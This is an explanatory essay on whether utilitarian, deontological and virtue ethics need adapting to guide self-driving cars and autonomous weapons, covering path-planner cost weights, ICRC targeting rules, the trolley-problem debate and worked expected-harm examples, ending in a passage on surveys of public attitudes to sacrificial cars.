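# Do deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics need adapting to guide autonomous weapons and self-driving cars?

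## What do these machines decide, and what do the three theories say?

Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics are the three main theories in normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act. Utilitarians hold that the right act or policy is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's well-being. Deontologists hold that duties and rights require some acts and forbid others, even when breaking them would have better results. Virtue ethicists hold that the right act is what a person of good character and practical wisdom would do. Philosophers developed all three as accounts of human conduct, and had in mind someone who faces a situation, weighs reasons, acts, and can answer for it afterwards.

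Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons now do things that would call for moral judgement if a person did them. A self-driving car does all the driving, at least in some conditions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Whether the three theories need adapting to guide these machines depends first on what the machines decide, and a car's decisions are mostly undramatic.

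### How a self-driving car picks a path

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras, radar and, in many designs, laser rangefinders. Software labels the objects they detect and predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. These predictions are probabilities. For example, a cyclist ahead will most likely ride straight on but may swerve round a drain.

The car then plans its path. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the textbook version, in which a search finds a collision-free path and an optimiser refines it into a smooth one that the vehicle can physically follow. Many planners produce a batch of candidate paths and give each a cost, a single number that adds up penalties for collision risk, hard braking, straying from the lane and lost time. The planner selects the path with the lowest cost and sends it to the steering and brakes, which is all engineers mean when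 they say that the car "chooses". The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with fresh sensor data.

Machine learning has made the procedure harder to inspect. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), engineers now use learned models either as the whole planner or to predict traffic and adjust how the planner scores possible paths. *DRIFT* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates 48 proposals in one pass and blends them into a single path instead of scoring them and taking the best. The code in such a system doesn't have to state how much a cyclist's safety counts against a passenger's time. That trade-off is in the network's learned parameters, and engineers have to infer it from how the car drives.

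That trade-off arises in ordinary traffic. Suppose a cyclist falls ten metres in front of a car, and the car starts braking hard a fifth of a second later on a dry road. From 30 km/h it stops in under seven metres, but from 50 km/h it is still travelling at about 35 km/h when it reaches the cyclist. The lower speed delays the passengers by a few seconds and may save the cyclist's life. Following distance involves the same trade-off. A car that stays one second behind a motorcycle instead of two saves a little road space, and the motorcyclist bears much of the added danger.

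The weights in the cost function settle such matters. Suppose a planner has three ways of dealing with a cyclist ahead, with these risks of serious injury per million encounters:

| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to everyone else | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 4 | 0 | none |
| Swing wide across the centre line | 1 | 2 | none |
| Wait behind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 seconds |

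If only injuries count, the car waits. If each second of delay also counts as 0.15 injuries per million, waiting totals 1 + (20 × 0.15) = 4 and swinging wide totals 3, so the car swings wide. If the cyclist's injuries then count half as much, the car squeezes past, because that totals 2, against 2.5 for swinging wide and 3.75 for waiting. Nearly all of these encounters end with nobody hurt, and no programmer picked a victim, but the weights still determined who bears the risk.

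*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) warns that developers have an incentive to favour their own passengers at the expense of weaker road users. It is also feasible to shift risk towards the car. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planner that balanced the risks of all road users lowered total risk the most, but put the car itself at slightly higher risk. The best-known puzzle about such cars, the trolley-style crash in which somebody must die, is a rare extreme of this everyday trade-off between the risks to different road users.

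### What an autonomous weapon selects

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile. The profile describes a type of object, such as a tank or missile, by features that sensors can measure, such as shape, heat, radar signature, speed and direction of travel. The person who activates the weapon knows what type of object it will hit, but not which one, nor exactly where or when.

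None of this requires artificial intelligence. A pressure mine's target profile contains only weight. Ships have long carried guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which fires on incoming missiles faster than any sailor could. According to *Warfare* (2026), Israel's Iron Dome finds objects by radar and uses features such as their direction and speed to determine whether they are viable targets. Human operators can usually supervise such systems, though they react far more slowly than the machines. Newer weapons search for targets. Some loitering munitions circle over an area until something below matches the profile, then dive into it. If a drone pilot picks out a vehicle and the software only locks on and steers, the ICRC does not count the drone as autonomous, because a person has selected the target.

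Some targets suit a profile much better than others. A tank or a military radar is a military object by nature, and remains one between the weapon's activation and its strike. A civilian bus is a target only while it is used for a military purpose, such as carrying troops to the front. It may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon finds it, and its radar signature would be the same. For this reason the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a rule confining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

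That proposal rests on two principles of just-war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, permits attacks on combatants and military objects and forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. It does not require equal losses on the two sides. Both principles require judgements about a particular attack, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them in advance for every strike the weapon might carry out.

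There is disagreement about which weapons count as autonomous, partly because the definition determines what a regulation would cover. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) contrast a "standard" view with a "demanding" one. On the standard view, shared by the US Department of Defense and the ICRC, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human input, so landmines and missile interceptors qualify. Demanding definitions also require something closer to a mind. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no such weapons. Other scholars require that a weapon can change its own internal states to reach a goal.

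Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites its own workings could hardly pass the legal reviews every new weapon needs, so a definition that requires this ability settles the question of legality in advance. They also find the standard view too broad for most purposes because, read literally, it might cover a propaganda chatbot that selects and "engages" people online. This breadth is less of a problem for ethics, because the standard view picks out the feature that is difficult for the moral theories, that no person chooses the individual target. The differences between a mine and a drone can be argued separately.

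Diplomats have had the same disagreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that Brazil, Ireland, Norway and others wanted the United Nations talks to drop the word "lethal", arguing that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The word stayed in the report that the UN expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, which includes a working description based on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that what a system was designed for does not matter. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as one formation, from a class of targets within which the system finds its own. A weapon that searches within a class falls under the description. It is still unclear whether a binding treaty will follow.

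Both kinds of machine are in service in late 2026. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some American and Chinese cities, though people still drive nearly all of the world's cars. The ICRC reports that militaries mostly use autonomous weapons under human supervision, against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but that the range of targets and situations is widening. AI-assisted weapons with partial autonomy have appeared in the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

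### The three theories in their ordinary form

The case for utilitarianism starts from impartiality. If suffering is bad, it is bad whoever suffers, and it is hard to see why an agent's own friends or fellow citizens should count for more. Since nobody knows the future, a utilitarian multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and prefers the act with the highest sum. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act, while rule utilitarians call an act right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. Rule utilitarians point out that people who calculate case by case make mistakes, favour themselves, and become impossible to rely on.

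A path planner that minimises a cost function partly resembles utilitarian reasoning. Goldsmith and Burton (2017), in *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners is Important*, observe that the mathematics of optimal decisions closely fits utilitarian reasoning, and that the moral content lies in whose well-being is counted and how much weight it gets. A car whose cost function counts its passengers double is optimising, but it is not following utilitarianism, which gives everyone's well-being equal weight.

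Deontologists hold that there are some things one may not do to a person, however useful. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose work is still central to deontology, offered two tests. Under the universal-law test, a person states the principle behind an act and asks whether she could will that everyone act on it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay fails, because if everybody did it, nobody would believe such promises and they would no longer secure loans. The humanity test forbids treating people merely as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the journey and has his own purposes in making it. The surgeon who kills the patient fails this test because the patient has not agreed to be used in this way.

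Kant gave little guidance on what to do when duties conflict. W. D. Ross addressed this problem in *The Right and the Good* (1930) with what he called prima facie duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself, and avoid doing harm. Each duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. Ross gave no formula for weighing them, and held that an overridden duty still has some effect, such as creating an obligation to make amends.

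Aristotle began with the person, who becomes honest or brave by practice, much as one learns a craft. Each virtue lies between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. The right point between them depends on the situation, and finding it takes practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. This view is strong where rules don't fully settle what to do. "Tell the truth" is a sound rule for a doctor with a grim diagnosis, but it doesn't cover when to speak, how much to say at once, or when to stop and listen.

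An old kind of example shows how the three theories differ. A dying man hands his neighbour his savings in cash, and she promises to give the money to his nephew. Nobody else knows about it. After the funeral she learns that the nephew is already rich and that the local hospice is about to close for lack of funds.

An act utilitarian would tell the neighbour to give the money to the hospice, provided no one would find out. A rule utilitarian would tell her to keep her word, because promises to the dying would be worthless if people broke them whenever they found a better use for the money. Kantians agree that she should keep it, but for a different reason. Breaking it would exploit a practice of promising that her own principle would destroy if everyone adopted it, and would treat the dead man as a mere source of funds. Ross would normally favour keeping the promise too, but he could accept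 breaking it if the money were the only way to save a child's life. The neighbour would then owe the nephew an explanation and perhaps repayment. A virtue ethicist would expect an honest woman to keep her promise without calculating the consequences, and a wise one to notice an option the others missed, which is to give the nephew his money and tell him about the hospice.

So four of the five advisers agree on the promise, but their agreement is fragile. Once the dying child is added to the case, Ross disagrees with the strict Kantian. Goldsmith and Burton find the same pattern in Aristotle's remarks on dying for one's friends. A utilitarian might also recommend that act, but for reasons that Aristotle would not recognise.

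### Three things that "adapting" can mean

People who say that a moral theory needs adapting for machines may want to change its content. For example, a strict duty never to expose an innocent person to danger rules out driving, because every car journey exposes somebody to a little danger. A deontologist might replace it with a duty not to impose more than a certain probability of harm, known as a risk threshold. This is a revision because the new duty permits acts that the old one forbade.

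Translation leaves the theory unchanged and produces a specification that a computer can follow. The ICRC's proposed limit on targets is an example. Under the principle of discrimination, an object is a legitimate target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action at the time of the attack, and no sensor measures that. A machine can follow the rule "Fire only at things with the signature of this type of tank", which deliberately covers fewer cases than the principle does. If the translation fails because the sensor mistakes a tractor for a tank, the specification is at fault, and the principle may still be sound.

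Finally, one can keep a theory's content and apply it to different agents. Goldsmith and Burton separate the decisions that AI systems make from the personal decisions of the people who build them. Their example is a computer scientist deciding whether to sign an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. A utilitarian estimates how many lives the technology would save and how many it would end. A deontologist may sign because killing is wrong, or decline because more accurate weapons would serve the just-war principles better. A virtue ethicist asks what sort of person and professional they would become by signing. None of them has to settle whether a weapon can have duties or a character, because the agent they are assessing is the scientist.

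## What changes when a machine carries out the decision?

A driver who brakes for a child sees the danger, decides and acts within a second or two. With a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon, engineers and commanders make the moral choices beforehand, for situations they can describe only in general terms, and the machine acts on those choices later.

Six features of delegating a decision to a machine might strain the three theories. People choose in advance, they know at most the probabilities of the outcomes, and one design runs in thousands of machines. The machine has no motives, its learned behaviour is hard to inspect, and it acts faster than anyone can step in. Most of these features are familiar from public policy and engineering, though rarely all together, and they do not all create problems for the same theory.

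### Choosing in advance, for a whole fleet

In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Nyholm (2023) retells the case in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. The ambulance's makers had to program it either always to put reaching the hospital first, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. Suppose that in some city the first setting would save ten patients a year and kill one pedestrian. Anyone may one day be the patient or the pedestrian, so the city council improves everyone's chance of survival by choosing that setting. A rule utilitarian can accept this if fear of the ambulances doesn't do too much harm.

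A deontologist has a harder time, because the answer seems to depend on when she asks the question. At the time of the vote, everybody gains and nobody in particular is under threat, but on the day of the accident an ambulance that could have stopped runs a man down. A human driver who saw him would face the choice again and could refuse to hit him, but the program removes that later choice.

Virtue ethicists have a more basic difficulty, because practical wisdom deals with particular cases and a programmer has to decide before any case arises. Kant's universal-law test is somewhat better suited to decisions made in advance, since Kantians already apply it to principles.

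People already make life-and-death decisions in advance. Legislators set speed limits knowing that more people will die if the limit is higher, and hospitals write rules for sharing out scarce beds before the patients arrive. When a machine carries out the decision, panic is no longer an excuse. People forgive a driver who panics and swerves the wrong way, but an engineer who specifies the same swerve has had months to think about it.

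When a whole fleet uses the same design, a slight tendency in how the cars drive can affect how many people are hurt. Suppose a car in the middle lane keeps a little further from lorries than from small cars, because colliding with a lorry does more damage. One driver with this habit would probably never hurt anyone by it. In a million cars, the same habit lowers the total harm from crashes, but people in small cars have slightly more crashes, and nobody asked for their consent. Utilitarians can handle this easily because releasing the software is a single act with the consequences of a whole policy, so the dispute between act and rule utilitarians nearly disappears. It is harder for deontologists, who usually think of a duty as owed to a person, because no one can identify the person to whom this duty is owed.

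Copying can even make a permissible choice objectionable. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, points out that an individual might decide to save a child instead of an elderly person, but that a law making every car do so looks like age discrimination. Makers of medicines and aircraft also copy one design many times, and regulators have ways to limit the dangers, such as requiring trials before release and grounding every aircraft of a type when they find a fault.

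### Does the trolley problem help?

Uncertainty about outcomes has caused the most argument. The dispute is over whether the trolley problem can guide the design of self-driving cars. Philippa Foot devised the original case in 1967. A trolley's brakes have failed, and its driver can either stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. The trolley problem is to explain why most people think the driver may steer but a surgeon may not kill one patient to supply organs for five, although the numbers are the same.

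Around 2015 it became common for journalists and researchers to put a self-driving car in the trolley's place. In 2016 Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, gave three reasons to distrust the comparison, which Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, restates:

- Trolley cases leave out all but a handful of considerations, whereas designers have to deal with everything that bears on a real road.
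- Trolley cases set responsibility aside. If a student asks whether pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley would mean prison, the teacher usually says to ignore that. When an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, people asked at once who was responsible.
- Anyone deciding a trolley case knows what each choice will lead to. Designers have only probabilities.

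Responsibility can change what the car ought to do, as well as who answers for it. In Nyholm's account, Antti Kauppinen and Kamm both argue that someone who recklessly creates a danger may have to bear more of it. Trolley cases don't raise this issue, because the people on the tracks are all equally innocent. Suppose a pedestrian is at the kerb and another driver is following the self-driving car too closely. If the car brakes gently, the pedestrian has a 2 in a million risk of injury. If it brakes sharply, the pedestrian is safe but the tailgater has a 3 in a million risk. A car that minimises expected harm brakes gently. But if the tailgater's risk counts for half because he brought it on himself, it is weighted as 1.5 in a million, and the car should brake sharply.

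Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, published a similar criticism in the same year and, as Nyholm reports, urged a move from trolley problems to risk management. Risk managers weight harms by their probability, as planners of flood defences and nuclear plants already do, and need a common scale to compare them. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30, which makes one death equivalent to about 700,000 hours of delay.

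Utilitarians can easily accommodate such risk calculations. Deontologists have more difficulty, because a duty not to kill doesn't settle what to do about a one-in-a-million chance of killing. They may have to add something like a risk threshold. Goodall still saw a role for thought experiments in stress-testing ideas about how to program a car.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, holds that the hard questions come up at crossings and junctions, and that extreme situations are a distraction. For example, a car may approach a crossing where a pedestrian might step out. A design that slows for everyone near the kerb protects pedestrians but delays everybody else, and a fleet repeats that choice thousands of times a day. Because the choice affects the whole city, Himmelreich wants the city to agree on an answer that balances competing interests.

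*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends trolley cases against four arguments, one of which is that such crashes won't happen. Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to control where it goes is unlikely to face the dilemma, and that a car fast enough to face it probably can't control whom it hits. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (Davnall, 2019) argues that the best response is always an emergency stop.

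Keeling grants for the sake of argument that the crashes won't happen, but denies that this matters. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law works well for many real gases. Similarly, an idealised crash can show which features of an act matter morally.

Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, which would kill him and save them. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so it must also matter whether one does harm or merely allows it.

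The comparison with physics is a little generous. Physicists have measured real gases and know where the ideal gas law fails, at high pressures for instance. Nobody can check in a comparable way whether a distinction that looks decisive in an imaginary crash still matters much when the chances are two in a million. But the motorcyclist case doesn't have to be likely to be a good counterexample to the claim that only harm matters.

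Nyholm and Smids's point about uncertainty is the more serious objection, since they hold that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. There are several ways the world might be, numbered 1 to n, and the car assigns each a probability p. An act has an outcome x in each of them, and every outcome has a moral value u(x). The best act is the one with the highest value of

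p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The probabilities account for uncertainty. Someone still has to supply u, and trolley cases can help, for example by showing whether a death the car causes is worse than one it fails to prevent. A utilitarian can accept this reply, but a deontologist may not, because Keeling's formula treats risking a death as being as bad as causing one multiplied by the probability of the death. Someone who thinks that people have a right not to be killed but no complaint about tiny risks needs a different formula, which trolley cases cannot supply.

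Keeling concedes most to the objection that cars cannot deliberate in the way trolley cases suggest. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm that compares everyone's chance of survival under each option and picks the option whose worst-placed person has the best chance. A real car may be unable to detect how many people are involved, let alone estimate each one's chances, and a trained neural network has no list of rules to which engineers could add such an instruction. Keeling accepts that these problems are decisive against algorithms like Leben's.

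He keeps a role for trolley cases by borrowing the utilitarian distinction between a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberating, and a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right. A utilitarian may believe that people do the most good when they act from gratitude and kindness and never calculate. Likewise, engineers and philosophers can use a principle drawn from trolley cases to judge a car's design without programming the principle into the car.

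Himmelreich argues that because people disagree about morality, society needs a political compromise instead of a moral answer. Keeling agrees that a policy has to win broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. If a majority wanted cars to protect the rich at the expense of the poor, there would still be a moral reason to refuse.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Keeling shows that trolley cases help identify what matters, while his critics show that these cases don't determine how much it matters at realistic probabilities. The weights in a path planner represent how much each consideration matters at those probabilities.

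Ruling out dramatic crashes doesn't remove the problem. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call regular traffic a continuous trolley problem and argue that a car cannot escape it by braking. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that every car will react somehow in an emergency, whether or not its makers planned the reaction.

### Motives, inspection and speed

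Kant distinguished acting from duty from acting in line with it. His example of the latter is a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. Misselhorn says a machine has no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law, so it isn't in the shopkeeper's position either. This troubles Kantians, and also virtue ethicists, who expect a good person to act with the right feelings. It doesn't trouble utilitarians, because a cyclist whom a self-driving car avoids is just as well off whatever the motive. Some philosophers also object that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, which matters most for weapons.

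Like machines, speed bumps and statutes have no motives, so people judge whoever installed or enacted them. But a self-driving car can sort road users into kinds and treat them differently, which a speed bump doesn't do. Misselhorn uses the term "functional moral agent" for a system that can identify morally relevant facts and respond to them, but denies that such a system bears any responsibility for what it does.

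Machine learning makes it hard to find out what an autonomous system is responding to. Misselhorn compares such systems with AlphaGo, the program that beat some of the world's best Go players. Its programmers supplied the learning procedure but could not foresee its moves. She would confine machines that learn their morality from examples to strictly controlled laboratories, because their behaviour is hard to predict and their decisions hard to reconstruct. According to an article from Brookings, an American think tank, the right course of action for a car may also depend so heavily on context that engineers cannot know it beforehand.

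Trained networks pose the most difficulty for Kantians, who need a principle to test, because a trained network has no stated principle. They pose less difficulty for virtue ethicists than one might expect, because Aristotle's virtues also come from practice and go beyond any set of rules, though a wise person can usually say afterwards what she noticed.

Utilitarians can judge a machine they don't understand by its accident record, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But fatal crashes are rare. There were about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013, so a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can estimate its death rate with much confidence. No army can collect comparable data on a new weapon before using it.

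There is too little time for a person to take over when things get difficult. Nyholm notes that human reactions are often too slow for a car to hand back control in an emergency. Misselhorn doubts that a weapon's supervisor could stay attentive for hours and then intervene within seconds, or could rationally overrule the machine when it is also the only source of information. This problem most affects the just-war principles, which call for judgement about each attack, and it leads to the worry about responsibility gaps.

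Still, engineers have long built devices that act before their users can. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, with a force that its makers fixed years earlier. American airbags of the 1990s had to inflate hard enough to protect adults who weren't wearing seat belts. They saved thousands of people and killed a number of children sitting in front. Regulators then allowed gentler airbags and told parents to put children in the back. The airbag had no motives, nobody could interrupt it, and people had chosen its force in advance for millions of cars without being certain of the results. Yet people could criticise and correct that choice without a new moral theory.

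But those airbags did not distinguish one person from another, and engineers could inspect the whole mechanism. A learned planner goes beyond that precedent because it predicts what each road user will do and shifts risk between them. An autonomous weapon goes further because it causes harm when it works as intended.

### Old theories, new theories or plain law?

Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, a paper for an American military ethics symposium, argues that just-war theory and the familiar moral theories remain relevant to autonomous weapons. Soldiers have used them for centuries to judge new weapons, and the concern about taking life is the same however the killing happens. The US Department of Defense tells commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Bain infers that this judgement must have a basis, such as the just-war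 tradition. He also distinguishes a fully autonomous weapon, which applies criteria that people have given it, from a weapon with full autonomy, which would develop its own ethical framework. No weapon can do that yet, and nobody could be sure the framework would match any human one.

Bain is right that the moral questions persist, but existing theories can be relevant without being sufficient. Discrimination and proportionality were always relevant to landmines, yet most states joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines outright because a pressure plate, unlike a soldier, cannot follow an order to spare civilians. Bain also compares the existing theories only with ethics that machines might write for themselves. It is more likely that people will revise the theories or turn them into new rules, and he gives no argument against that.

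Misselhorn asks whether people building artificial moral agents can rely on moral theories designed for human social life. She gives no single answer, but some of her cases suggest that these theories fit machines poorly. One comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man able to save either his wife or a stranger. Williams said that if the man first checks whether his principles let him prefer his wife, he has "one thought too many". A machine has no such attachments, and if its makers gave it favourites, it would lose the impartiality that was supposed to be its advantage. Misselhorn also worries that programming forces people to settle dilemmas that may have no right answer, and so to approve deaths deliberately. She thinks picking victims at random fails to respect the value of a life.

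The case of the wife proves less than it seems to, because people already hold roles in which they must set their attachments aside. A judge may not try her own son, and a doctor who allocates kidneys may not move her husband up the list. Theories that can guide the doctor's decisions also provide some of the guidance a car's designers need.

Misselhorn's own guideline that machines should not make life-and-death decisions gives her doubt better support. The guideline makes sense for weapons, but it is hard to say what would comply with it in the case of cars because, as she acknowledges, developers can favour passengers through technical settings that make no explicit reference to life or death. If such settings count as life-and-death decisions, no self-driving car could comply, and if they don't, the guideline doesn't cover most of the car's effects on people.

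By contrast, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argue that machines need hardly any ethics of their own. On their view, legislatures and courts have already settled the important questions about driving, such as speeding and running red lights, and a self-driving car should obey the law. Where the law leaves a choice to the owner, a program they call an ethics bot would infer her values from her past behaviour. If she buys recycled paper and gives to an environmental charity, for example, her car would choose cleaner fuel. For the very rare crash that neither law nor personal values cover, they would let the car pick at random and have no-fault insurance pay. They are stricter about weapons, and want a person to be able to call off the mission at any time.

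They are right that a car can behave acceptably without reasoning about morality, as Keeling's distinction between a procedure and a criterion also implies. But the law is much less precise than a path planner needs. A statute may require due care around cyclists without specifying how many seconds a car should wait to avoid a given risk to them, and the planner's weights have to imply some answer.

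The Etzionis maintain that if society leaves a decision to individuals, it has ruled that the decision isn't truly harmful. One of their own examples counts against this. Tesla let owners set how far their cars kept from the vehicle in front, and a shorter gap is more dangerous for a motorcyclist ahead. Legislators may not have considered that risk. Once they do, they will have to weigh the motorcyclist's safety against the owner's time, and the Etzionis' proposal gives them no way to do that.

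## How would a utilitarian car choose in a crash?

In an emergency, a utilitarian car would estimate the expected harm of each manoeuvre open to it, counting everyone's harm equally, and take the one with the lowest total. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, set out an early version of the sum, which has the same form as Keeling's but adds up harms instead of moral values. For a manoeuvre with possible outcomes 1 to n,

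expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ,

where s is the severity of an outcome. Goodall regards the probabilities as the hardest part technically and the severities as the hardest part morally.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car carrying one passenger, too close for the car to stop in time. Another driver is approaching in the oncoming lane, and a bystander is standing on the pavement. The car has three possible manoeuvres, with these risks of death:

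| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

If death is the only harm and every death counts as 1, the total is the expected number of deaths, and the utilitarian car steers onto the pavement. If it did so in a thousand such crashes, about 150 people would die, compared with 310 if it always braked in its lane.

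Many people will object that the sum leaves out two facts: the pedestrian walked into the road, and the bystander was safe until the car turned towards her. A utilitarian can reply that both people have the same interest in staying alive, and that sparing the bystander by swerving into the other lane would result in 30 more deaths per thousand crashes.

Mounting the pavement is also normally illegal. Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, examine how self-driving cars could be allowed to do this, or to exceed the speed limit, when it reduces risk. They think neither today's traffic rules nor special rules for such cars would work, and instead propose building "ethical goal functions" into the car's software.

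Leben's algorithm, which protects whoever is worst placed, would choose the oncoming lane, because nobody there faces a risk above 0.10. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, give a case that counts against his rule. A car can go straight on, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. Leben's car swerves, which doubles the expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Someone who doesn't know which of the four people she will be has a 45% chance of dying if the car swerves and 22.5% if it doesn't, so it is hard to see why she would want it to swerve.

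### What counts as harm?

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected deaths hits her. Goodall expects many people to find this unfair, because the car targets the rider who paid for her own protection. For the same reason, it would hit whichever of two vehicles had the better safety rating. If engineers instead measured harm by insurers' damage estimates, it would hit the cheaper of two cars.

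Utilitarians can reply that hitting helmeted riders would discourage people from wearing helmets. Suppose a helmet cuts the risk of dying in a crash from 10% to 6%, and self-driving cars face this choice 50 times a year. Hitting the helmeted rider every time saves two lives a year (50 × 0.04). But another 10,000 motorcyclists crash each year for other reasons, and if one in twenty of them has stopped wearing a helmet for fear of the cars, 20 more people die (500 × 0.04). A utilitarian would then forbid the practice, but only because of how riders respond. That reason depends on riders finding out about the practice, which would be unfair even if they never did.

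Age makes the choice harder, because minimizing deaths and minimizing lost years of life can require different choices. Goodall quotes the crash researcher Leonard Evans, who reported that when a 70-year-old driver collides with a 20-year-old driver, the older driver is three times as likely to die. Suppose a self-driving car must hit one of them, with a 30% risk of killing the older driver or a 10% risk of killing the younger. A car programmed to minimize expected deaths would hit the younger driver. But if the older driver can expect to live another 15 years and the younger another 60, the expected losses are 4.5 and 6 years of life, so a car programmed to minimize lost years would hit the older driver.

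The second method is closer to utilitarianism, because a longer life usually contains more well-being. By the same reasoning, a seriously ill person gets less protection than a healthy person of the same age. Utilitarianism can therefore favor some people's survival over others' even though it gives equal weight to everyone's well-being.

The weight given to injuries relative to deaths can also change the car's choice. In the scene with the pedestrian, suppose that braking and mounting the pavement would each leave an expected 0.5 people seriously injured, and that swerving into the oncoming lane, where both people have seat belts and airbags, would leave 0.2. If a serious injury counts as a fraction w of a death, the total expected harm is 0.15 + 0.5w for mounting the pavement and 0.18 + 0.2w for swerving into the oncoming lane. These are equal when w is 0.1, so the car should swerve into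 the oncoming lane if a serious injury counts as more than a tenth of a death.

For illustration, Contissa and colleagues count paralysis of both legs as 0.6 of a death and the loss of one leg as 0.3. Goodall would start from rules most people accept, such as preferring injury to death. But if that rule were absolute, the car would cause any number of injuries to avoid the slightest extra risk of a death, which few utilitarians would accept.

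The car also has to make these estimates in a fraction of a second. The pavement is only 0.03 better than the oncoming lane in the original table, so if the bystander's true risk is 0.16 instead of 0.12, the car chooses wrongly. Such errors don't cancel out, since a planner that always picks the lowest estimate tends to pick manoeuvres whose risk it has underestimated, for example because a parked van hides a second person on the pavement. Engineers could allow for this by having the car brake in its lane unless another manoeuvre looks better by a wide margin. Goodall would have the car brake and evade whenever the right action is uncertain. A utilitarian can accept either rule as the best way to limit harm with unreliable estimates, so adopting one changes the decision procedure without changing the theory.

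### Would people buy the car?

A car that minimises deaths will sometimes sacrifice its own passenger. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked 1,928 Americans how they felt about that. They ran six online surveys in 2015, when very few people had ridden in a self-driving car, and recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

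In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85. But in the second survey, only 23% of 451 people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

They were much less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a relative riding with them. The median was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among programs. A program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

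The last two surveys were about regulation. Among 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Among another 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

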